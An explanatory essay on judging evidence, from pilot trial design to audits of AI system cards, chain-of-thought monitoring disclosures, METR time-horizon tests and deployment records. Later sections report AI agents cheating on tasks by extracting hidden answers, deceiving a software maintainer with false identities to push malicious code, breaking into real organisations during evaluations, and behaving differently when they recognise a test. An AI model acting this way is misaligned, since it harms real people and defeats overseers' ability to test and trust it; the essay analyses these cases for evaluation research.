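In their model, researchers run a small pilot trial. If its result is statistically significant, the treatment goes on to a larger trial, and if that is significant too, the whole population gets the treatment. The value of the pilot is

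E[Test₁ × Test₂ × effect],

where each Test is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the effect is the average benefit in the population. The researchers have a fixed budget for the pilot and choose which groups to enrol.

In an invented example of how a narrow pilot can help, a teaching method raises scores by 0.10 in one kind of school and by 0.02 in another, and the two kinds are equally common. The pilot's standard error is 0.10, so its estimate has to reach about 0.20 to be significant. A pilot with equal numbers of pupils from both kinds of school has an expected estimate of 0.06 and a 9% chance of a significant result. A pilot in the first kind alone has an expected estimate of 0.10 and a 17% chance. The method works in both kinds of school, so the representative pilot is more likely to lead researchers to abandon a useful method.

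Li and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently small budget, the best pilot enrols only one group. If the larger trial is representative and the treatment isn't expected to do harm on average, this is the group with the highest value of

(W × expected effect + covariance with the population's effect) / √cost,

where W is a positive weight. The covariance measures how well the group's result predicts the population's. Because of the square root, a group that costs four times as much per person has to score twice as high on the top line to be worth choosing. If the researchers expect the treatment to work equally well for everyone, only cost matters, and they should enrol whoever is cheapest to recruit.

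As a pilot's budget grows, the best choice of participants gets closer to a representative sample. A large pilot has little random error, so the main remaining risk is that the treatment helps the participants but harms the population on average, or the reverse, and only a representative sample avoids this risk.

To see how the best pilot design depends on sample size, Li and colleagues simulated a pilot for a real American trial, which enrolled 6,320 lower-achieving students to test a lesson about how ability can grow. They divided schools into six types and assumed that the lesson would help most in one of them. With fewer than 323 students, the best pilot used only schools of that type. Representative sampling beat that design above 823 students and was close to the best possible above about 2,000. These thresholds depend on assumptions about the size and variation of the effects, and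 would differ for another treatment.

The result also assumes that what happens next depends only on a significance test, and that the pilot doesn't influence the design of the larger trial. Researchers who could weigh the pilot's evidence in other ways might choose a different sample. The result also depends on the larger trial, which can show that a treatment that passed the pilot doesn't help the population. Without that trial, enrolling one group is still best on a small enough budget, but researchers may have to choose a group whose results better predict the population's.

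A pilot in the most promising schools can support a decision to run a larger trial, and a claim about schools of that type. A title claiming that the lesson "helps students" would overstate the evidence, even though the sample was the right one for a pilot.

### Harmless variations and new problems

If a score falls after a change, a tester has to know whether the new version is still the same problem. The tester can't decide this from the score, because someone who counted a variation as harmless only when models scored equally well on it would never find a weakness.

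Writing out the solution to both versions can help show whether a variation has changed the difficulty. Changing Alice's four brothers to three doesn't alter any step. Giving her 4,000 sisters keeps the same rule but makes the addition longer, so a failure might be an arithmetic error. People who know the subject can also try both versions and see whether one is harder. By either test, redundant information should make no difference. Yet average scores rose when Nezhurina and colleagues added the sentence "Alice is female", which the word "she" had already made clear.

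Some tests change several things at once. *General365* (2026) expands 365 handwritten problems into 1,095 variants by altering either the surface wording or the constraints, while trying to keep the core reasoning skills the same. A new constraint can make a problem more difficult, so a lower score on those variants is harder to interpret than a lower score after names are changed. *Absurd World* (2026) avoids this by varying a problem's rules separately from its surface form. If a model fails only when the rules change, the wording is probably not the cause.

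Translation can also change what a test measures. Gaikwad dropped the copyright requests because the model reproduced English song lyrics when asked but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Its Yoruba answers would have counted as safe only because it lacked the ability to give unsafe ones. Moving the cut-off by three hours in the sepsis study also changed what was measured, because a score from after the illness begins may only confirm what doctors already suspect instead of predicting the illness.

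## Audits of AI developers' published documents

AI companies usually publish a system card or model card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. A reader can list the card's claims and compare them with the tested conditions, as with a paper, but this is harder because of how developers produce these documents.

The developer chooses the tests, and no journal or outside reviewer has to approve the model card before the product goes on sale. The model, or the software around it, may change between the test and the release. Much of the evidence is private, including test questions, the programs that run the tests, and sometimes the model itself.

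Readers of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 need some care to work out which system a result describes. The two products share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners, while Fable 5 is for the public and has extra classifiers, programs that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other topics. When a classifier triggers in the Claude apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A test of Mythos 5 therefore covers a system most people can't use, and someone using Fable 5 may get answers from two different models.

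Anthropic identifies what it tested fairly well. It tested the final version of the model unless the card notes otherwise, and it marks which of the two products it used. But two days after publishing the card, it changed one safeguard's behavior and issued a revision.

The cards are also long. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards with about 476,000 words in total, and the system cards average about 30,700 words each. It found that developers who report the same benchmark may use different tools, subsets of questions or amounts of reasoning. Anthropic takes most of its rivals' scores from the rivals' own publications or public leaderboards, so a single table in a card can mix several set-ups.

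### Claims that an outsider can verify

In *From Claim to Check* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Chaudhury examined whether readers could verify AI developers' claims using only the material released with them. The audit scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on a six-part rubric. Only 21% (about 13) were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and no access to the material needed to repeat it.

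Chaudhury calls this a proof of concept, which is fair given the small sample. If the 61 claims were a random selection, the 95% interval would run from about 13% to 33%. The sample also averages fewer than four claims per document. A long card contains far more, so the result depends heavily on which claims an auditor picks.

A larger audit, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, found a higher rate. It rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models. Overall, 38.1% were rated well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3% were rated well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

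Mahule's 95% interval for the first figure, 33.5% to 42.8%, is almost exactly what 412 unrelated claims would give. But Mahule's claims came from 92 documents, and claims in the same document probably share its strengths and faults, so the real uncertainty is likely to be greater. The two audits also used different documents and scales, so the gap between 21% and 38% is weak evidence about whether some developers are more open than others.

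Both audits measure disclosure, so a true claim that rests on an undisclosed test would fail, while a false claim would count as verifiable if the developer published everything needed to disprove it.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, checked far more results by using a mechanical approach. They combined public records of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and looked for the settings needed to rerun each test. For an ordinary benchmark, these were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. For tests of agents, the settings also included the harness (the software that runs a model through a test and manages its tools and memory), the plan and the limits on the run.

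At least one of these basic settings was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' included 0.0%. The developers' figure may be zero partly because many results came from converters and copies of leaderboards, where a setting that a developer printed in a footnote could easily have been lost.

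Reuel and colleagues also found evidence that the missing settings matter. In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5%. Such comparisons are rare, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

### Elicitation details in biological and chemical tests

Some of the most important claims in a system card are about whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. STREAM is a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of this ability, covering the test questions, grading, elicitation, scores, human comparison and interpretation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used it to compare reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini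 2.5 Pro.

For most of the tests, two analysts scored the report separately, and the group then settled disagreements. They sent the results to the three companies for comment before finalising them. McCaslin had also led the work on the checklist. The three reports came out before the checklist existed, so a low score doesn't mean that a developer ignored a known standard.

Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were at least partly met in one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met in one or more. No single report came close to meeting all 16. In the o3 report, the best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and another met eight of 22. The highest counts for a test in the other reports were 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and five of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

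None of the three reports met the other seven criteria, which included a full account of elicitation. Without that account, a reader who learns that a model failed a test of weapons knowledge can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the testers prompted it poorly.

The reports also contained no example questions. Anthropic described one of its tests as 33 private questions on biological weapons, which could have tested anything from recalling facts to planning a procedure. With 33 questions, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. No developer stated concretely what result would have changed its conclusion. A developer that sets such a threshold in advance can't easily move it after seeing the score.

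The Gemini report included no scores for human experts. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They note that the comparison is uneven on one of the six, a virology test, because the experts answered a harder version than the model did.

The comparison covers only how three companies, already among the most open, reported on benchmarks. It doesn't assess whether any of the tests measured risk well, and reporting may have changed since spring 2025.

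### Missing facts about the testers

*STREAM* covers the test itself, but a reader may also want to know who ran it and under what constraints. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 for this context. The reports came from developers and outside evaluators. Each report received 0 (nothing), 1 (minimal) or 2 (comprehensive) on each of nine items, and the average was 0.86.

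| Item | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity (how the developer or others chose and paid the testers) | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information on testers' access and resources, and none gave comprehensive information. This makes any claim that testers found no problem hard to assess. Readers can't tell whether testers had two days with a version that refuses dangerous requests or two months with a version that doesn't, which would be a much stronger test.

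Reports from the same company also varied. Four Google DeepMind documents averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, in order of publication. Outside evaluators' reports were only slightly fuller than developers' own, averaging just under 1 compared with about 0.8.

Staufer and colleagues state that they scored how thorough the reporting was, not the quality of the work. So a report gets full marks for review if it says that nobody reviewed the test and justifies this.

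Software can score many more documents, but its scores need checking too. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to find and rate the public documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. The largest deficit was in documentation on deception, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points (four per model).

Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored around 80% in this audit. xAI's score is hard to reconcile with the view of Campsie and colleagues that the first Grok with extensive documentation was Grok 4.6, a later model than any in the audit. The scoring models may have given too much credit for brief or scattered statements. The audit also measures only completeness.

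### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Developers can monitor a model's written reasoning, called a chain of thought, for signs that the model is about to do something harmful. This works only if the chain of thought contains the model's real reasoning in a form that a monitor can read.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about this. Davies first published the audit in July 2026 with a different co-author, Oliver Guest, and the later version covers documents up to mid-October. It uses five indicators:

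| Indicator | What the developer should disclose | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw reasoning and details of the model's design, for qualified outsiders | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text matches the computation behind the answer | Partial | Partial | Partial |
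| Detection | How much harmful behaviour the monitor misses | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better monitoring works with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full | Full | Full |

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible, because at least one company has reported each. Their table fully supports this only for uplift. For the other four, none of the three companies got more than a partial mark, so the table shows only that partial reporting is feasible. What the companies left out may be harder to report. For example, none reports a full set of faithfulness tests, and raw reasoning is commercially sensitive.

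These marks are for disclosure, so a company can get full marks for reporting bad news. OpenAI got a full mark for uplift, although its card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The marks also don't rank the companies' models by how easy they are to monitor, because each company defines and tests these properties differently.

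A monitor's score in a card applies to the monitor the developer tested, which may differ from the one in use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor was not running. The company later said the monitor would probably have caught them. Davies and Bearman ask developers to list important differences between the tested monitor and the one in use.

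### One audit checked against the card

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a longer report by a Norwegian research institute. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models, so this is also an audit of reporting.

They found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. They found the same problem at OpenAI and Google, but credited Anthropic with saying more than either about how its models compare with rivals and whether test questions had leaked into the training data. According to Simula, outsiders couldn't run the models at all when it published the summary, because a US export-control order had led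 Anthropic to shut them down worldwide.

Simula's most serious charge is that Anthropic reported declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. A reader can check this against the card's executive summary, and the result varies by decline.

The first charge concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Simula, the institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Anthropic doesn't mention this result in the executive summary, where it describes the model's behaviour as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" and slightly worse than another predecessor's. The charge holds up, but the ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and one from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold.

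The charge is weaker for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Simula is right that the model got worse, but Anthropic reports "some regressions" in the executive summary. The more useful criticism is that Anthropic's fix may not apply to other companies' products built on the same model. Anthropic says it largely dealt with the problem by changing the instructions the model receives on claude.ai, its own site, but those companies use their own instructions.

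Simula reports that the model and its safeguards became less effective against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic reports the best result so far on one outside benchmark, and scores between those of two predecessors on tests of coding and computer use. These accounts can both be true, because a score between those of two predecessors is a decline from one of them. Simula's summary leaves out the record result, and a reader who saw only that result could miss the decline.

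Simula also objects to a hidden safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. The objection seems to describe the first version of the card. Anthropic's revision of 11 June replaced the safeguard with one that switches to an Opus model, and the Claude apps notify users when this happens. Auditors need to record which version they read, because a document like this can change within two days.

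### Working through two claims

The steps for checking a paper also apply to a single sentence from a developer. In the first example, a claim about capability, OpenAI wrote on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. A model saturates a benchmark when it scores so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer measure improvement.

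The second example is the conclusion, in the executive summary of Anthropic's card, that alignment risk "is low". Alignment risk is the risk that a model causes harm through its own unwanted behaviour, rather than by helping a person who intends harm. Anthropic has since released newer models, but the card is a good example because this conclusion covers two products.

| | Capability: "saturates ARC-AGI-3" | Safety: alignment risk "is low" |
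|---|---|---|
| Version tested | GPT-6 Astra | Final versions of Mythos 5 or Fable 5, depending on the test |
| Elicitation | Two harnesses, one standard and one with features that OpenAI designed | Includes attempts to make the model act stealthily, and to suppress its internal signs of awareness that it is in a test |
| Conditions covered | The benchmark's puzzles, with a score of 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the other | Trial use, simulated conversations, sabotage tests, and tests by two outside bodies |
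| Conditions missing | Other harnesses, such as one that a customer builds | Long use by the general public, and tests that the model could not recognise as tests |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published both of Astra's scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). One score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models the same way, and the foundation considers that score the fair one for comparisons. The other comes from the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing context, or what stays in the model's limited working memory during a long task.

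The claim is true with one harness and false with the other, and the wording doesn't specify which is meant. A score of 62.7% leaves plenty of room for a better model to score higher. Someone comparing Astra with a rival needs the standard score, unless the rival has an equally good adapter. Someone assessing what Astra could do if misused should look at 99.9%, because a capable user would also give it the best available software. OpenAI could have removed the ambiguity by adding "with our context management" to the sentence.

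Anthropic's conclusion is harder to check because "low" is a judgement based on many tests, without a score that could contradict it. The card discloses the main weakness, which is that Mythos 5 often recognises that it is in a test and doesn't always say so in its reasoning. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, low rates of bad behaviour in tests will underestimate the rate in use. Anthropic sensibly ran experiments to suppress this awareness, but nobody can be sure that the experiments removed it completely.

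Anthropic also extends its conclusion from one product to another. In its launch announcement, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and reasoned that Fable 5's would be similar, "given that they are the same underlying model". This is a plausible prediction about a configuration with different safeguards, and it isn't the only evidence, because the card has a separate section on tests of Fable 5 with its safeguards on. But far more people use Fable 5, and behaviour too rare to appear in tests can still occur among millions of conversations. Anthropic notes in the card that general release creates new ways for harm to arise.

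In the card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites "increased uncertainty" after incidents in later cybersecurity evaluations of this model family. The earlier conclusion could still have been reasonable given the evidence available in June.

The June card's conclusion about weapons is a better example of how to word a risk judgment. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but added that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. People who read only the executive summary can see how close this decision was, which they can't learn about alignment from the word "low".

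### Spot checks on long documents

Checking every claim this way would take far too long, so most readers check a few and trust the rest if those hold up. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how much readers can infer from those few checks. They developed the model for AI-written texts, but the arithmetic is the same for any document.

Suppose a document contains n claims, of which f are false, and a reader checks b of them at random. The chance that the reader misses every false claim is the number of ways to choose b claims from the true ones, divided by the number of ways to choose b from all of them:

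C(n − f, b) / C(n, b).

If only one claim is false, this simplifies to 1 − b/n. An auditor who checks five claims would miss it half the time in a document with ten claims, and 94% of the time in one with 80.

To find out how much a clean check should raise a reader's confidence, suppose that half of all such documents contain one false claim and the other half contain none. If p is the share of sound documents and q is the chance of missing the error, the probability that a document is sound after it passes is

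p / (p + (1 − p)q).

| Claims in the document | Chance that five checks miss one false claim | Probability that a document is sound after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 67% |
| 20 | 75% | 57% |
| 40 | 88% | 53% |
| 80 | 94% | 52% |

For the longest document, a check that finds no false claims raises the reader's confidence by less than two percentage points. A developer could make its card more likely to pass, even unintentionally, by adding true but trivial claims. As a document grows, a reader has to check more claims to learn as much from the result. If a flawed document contains two false claims, a reader who wants to be 80% sure that a document has none needs to check five claims out of ten, or 40 out of 80.

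Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on documents assembled from thousands of labelled claims in fact-checking datasets, and the results matched it. A match was almost certain because they drew the claims at random and took the labels as correct. Real checkers make mistakes, and the errors in a real document may cluster in one chapter.

Spot checks work better when errors are common. If 16 of the 80 claims were false, five checks would miss all of them only 32% of the time. Spot checks are therefore a reasonable way to identify a careless document, but they are likely to miss a single important error in a careful one. The Fable 5 card, which is more than 300 pages long, contained a few isolated errors about the conditions tested. Among the corrections of 11 June, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on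 a business simulation.

Private evidence makes false claims harder to detect. If Chaudhury's rate of 21% applied to a card with 80 claims, outsiders could verify about 17. If one claim were false, and equally likely to be any of the 80, outsiders who checked all 17 would still miss it 79% of the time.

Random selection is usually a bad choice for a reader who cares about a particular decision. That reader can start from the risk conclusion, identify the two or three results it depends on, and use all five checks on them. The formula doesn't capture the advantage of this approach because it weights every claim equally.

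### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have several reasons for leaving things out, and some are good. A question from a weapons test may contain dangerous information. Publishing a benchmark's questions can spoil it, because the text may end up in the training data of later models. Davies and Bearman add that competitors could train their own models on raw reasoning, which sometimes contains dangerous material that the final answer omits. They quote Anthropic's concern that information about a model's architecture "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks".

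Other reasons are commercial or organisational. Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation takes money and staff, and that the engineers, safety researchers and communications teams who would produce it often work separately. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) list trade secrets, privacy and security as the usual grounds for restricting access, and warn that such restrictions also make it easier for a company to misrepresent its system.

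These reasons explain some of the gaps the audits found much better than others. Security is a strong reason to withhold a question about growing a virus, though Reed and colleagues suggest that one partly redacted example would often be enough. Their checklist also accepts a missing detail if the developer explains that it is sensitive and an outside party vouches for it. It is hard to see how an attacker could use the number of test runs, the maximum answer length or the score that would have changed the developer's mind. A competitor might learn a little from published elicitation methods, which is a real drawback, but the developer could instead show them to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement.

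### Full disclosure of a weak test

A developer could answer all of these requests and still have run a poor test. Reuel and colleagues give "adequacy not rigor" as the key limitation of their completeness score, which records whether information is present but not whether the test was good. The VERSIO-AI checklist, which Gringras and Salahshoor propose for research papers, has the same limitation where it asks only for disclosure. If companies start to compete on such scores, the easiest way for them to improve is to report more about the tests they already run.

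OpenAI's report on o3 disclosed the relevant test setting, but the result was still misleading. The report used the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find problems in laboratory procedures, and stated that each question had a single correct choice. On this version, o3 scored 59%, the same as an earlier model, o1. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments.

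SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct choice. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, hiding the improvement. The question sets also differed slightly, which could account for part of the change.

SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not using it. Reed and colleagues argue that OpenAI could still have explained what the choice of format meant for the result, as it did for another test in the same report. That explanation would only have warned readers that the test might be too easy, but finding out whether o3 had improved required running the harder test.

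## Outside tests and deployment records of AI systems

When an outsider tests a model, the result can still depend on a scoring choice that few readers will notice. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks to estimate how long a task it could complete. The model cheated in some runs, and METR's answer depended on how it scored them:

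| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

### Time horizons and long tasks

METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the team pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has two unknowns, and one way to write it is

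chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 10 hours and b at 1, the model would complete 80% of 2.5-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

A strong model completes nearly all the short tasks, so the estimate depends mostly on the few long ones. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

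For a simplified calculation, suppose b is 1 and all 31 long tasks take 16 hours. A model that completes 40% of them has a horizon of about 11 hours. At 80% the horizon is 64 hours, and at 95% it is about 300 hours. Completing only about five more tasks raises the horizon from 64 hours to about 300, so any claim that a model can do a week's work is weak. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

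METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy the task had ruled out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Counting such runs as failures gives the share of tasks the model solves as instructed, which a customer would want to know. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Counting them as successes gives finding a leaked answer the same credit as days of programming. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Cheating may also vary with the prompts and the wording of the instructions, in which case the measured time horizon depends on these as well as on the scoring.

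METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside test's conclusion rested in part on the developer's evidence.

Even a precise horizon would support only a narrow claim, because the tasks are self-contained and software can grade them. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. None of the tasks involved a conversation with a person, so a horizon of several months wouldn't show that a model could replace someone on a shared project. METR also estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, which matches the 3/n rule for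 a failure rate of 1%.

METR updated the measure in November with new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models continued to improve quickly on some tasks but were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A claim about "research ability" based only on the older, automatically graded tasks would not have accounted for this weakness.

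### The UK institute's 122 runs

Some outside tests reveal behaviour that the testers weren't trying to measure. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

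The report's figures give this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent, so 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol are not reliable estimates of how often each model does this. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Some of the nine runs might have gone normally without the first. The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence too. Even if their 44 runs were independent, the true rate across them could be as high as about 7%, and each model had only about nine runs.

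The settings also differed from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access to download tools. It hadn't told them not to use that access against real people. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to exceed their scope, but some agents did so even with correct instructions.

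The runs therefore can't show how often a public product would do this. They do show that at least one model, without instructions to deceive anyone, will try to deceive real people to complete a task. This refutes the general claim that alignment training prevents such behaviour. AISI admits that it had relied on something close to this claim, since it had not been clear that well-trained models needed an explicit instruction.

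Ordinary use could be riskier in one respect, because a business that leaves an agent working overnight may not stop it quickly when something goes wrong or review what it did. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert and then reviewed all 122, using software and experts.

### Failed isolation

AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. Scientific American also reported that the agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes, the closed environments that separate a test from other systems. In other tests from the same period, developers wrongly assumed that the tests were isolated.

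At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations dated back to April. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during safety testing. METR later investigated and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

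A mistaken description of the test conditions is harder to detect than an untested condition. Suppose a developer writes in its system card that it tested a model on an isolated network, and believes this, but the network was not isolated. A reader who compares the claim with the stated conditions will find that they match. The error appears only in records of what the agents connected to, which outsiders rarely see. AISI discovered its own incident this way, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine.

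Failed isolation also makes the results harder to interpret. An agent that attacks a real company while believing the company is part of an exercise has shown skill, but not a willingness to do real harm. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that their targets were real.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic disclosed in its card that Mythos 5 often recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, calls this ability evaluation awareness when a model also adapts its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely.

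Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as ordinary use, and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in only about 0.1% of them. Testers who run 300 tests would have a 74% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If they saw none, the 3/n rule would seem to put the rate in ordinary use below 1%. But the model would have classified only about 30 of those tests as ordinary use, so the bound should be about 10%. The testers can't make this correction because they don't know which tests the model failed to recognise.

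Testers who lack a Finnish result can get one by writing to the model in Finnish, but they have no equally simple way to make the model classify a test as real use.

Gasser (2026) reports that frontier models can detect the purpose of an evaluation. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

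Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. But METR would worry if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to hide them. An ordinary test before release can't distinguish better behaviour from better concealment. METR thinks that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

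### What a deployment record needs

Deployment records avoid part of this problem because their cases come from real use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines other weaknesses in such records, using automated driving as its example. California required companies to report each disengagement during testing, roughly each time a car left automated mode. Readers used the reports to rank the companies, although the state had never intended them for comparison.

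A ranking needs a defined event, a count of exposure (how much opportunity each system had to fail) and a matching domain, meaning similar conditions of use. An invented example shows why:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 20 | 6 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 3 |
| City miles | 1 million | 2 million |
| City crashes | 11 | 6 |
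| City crashes per million miles | 11 | 3 |

Driving system B looks safer than system A because it had fewer crashes, but A had fewer crashes per mile. However, A drove mostly on motorways, and its crash rate in cities was nearly four times B's. Even the city rates aren't comparable if A's records include every scrape and B's include only crashes that caused injuries.

US federal rules require companies to report certain crashes, but the reports do not include miles driven, and several reports may describe the same crash. A study of Waymo's driverless cars compared crashes over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider this stronger evidence, as long as the benchmarks come from similar roads and conditions. Only the operator had the mileage data the study needed, so the party best able to do the analysis had an interest in its outcome.

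Claims about rare events require far more exposure. Showing with 95% confidence that a system causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a death. If the 7.14 million miles had included no deaths, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would still have been about 42 per 100 million miles.

Lin and colleagues propose that researchers write an "evaluation contract" before they treat operating data as a comparison of systems. The contract should specify the ability they want to compare, the outcome they measure, the exposure, the domain, how the data arose and what they compare the system with.

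Reports on language models need the same information. AISI reports "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios", but doesn't say how many ordinary sessions anyone has checked for it. AISI found some of the 19 actions in its own tests only by going back through every run. If most companies don't search their logs this way, a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing happened.

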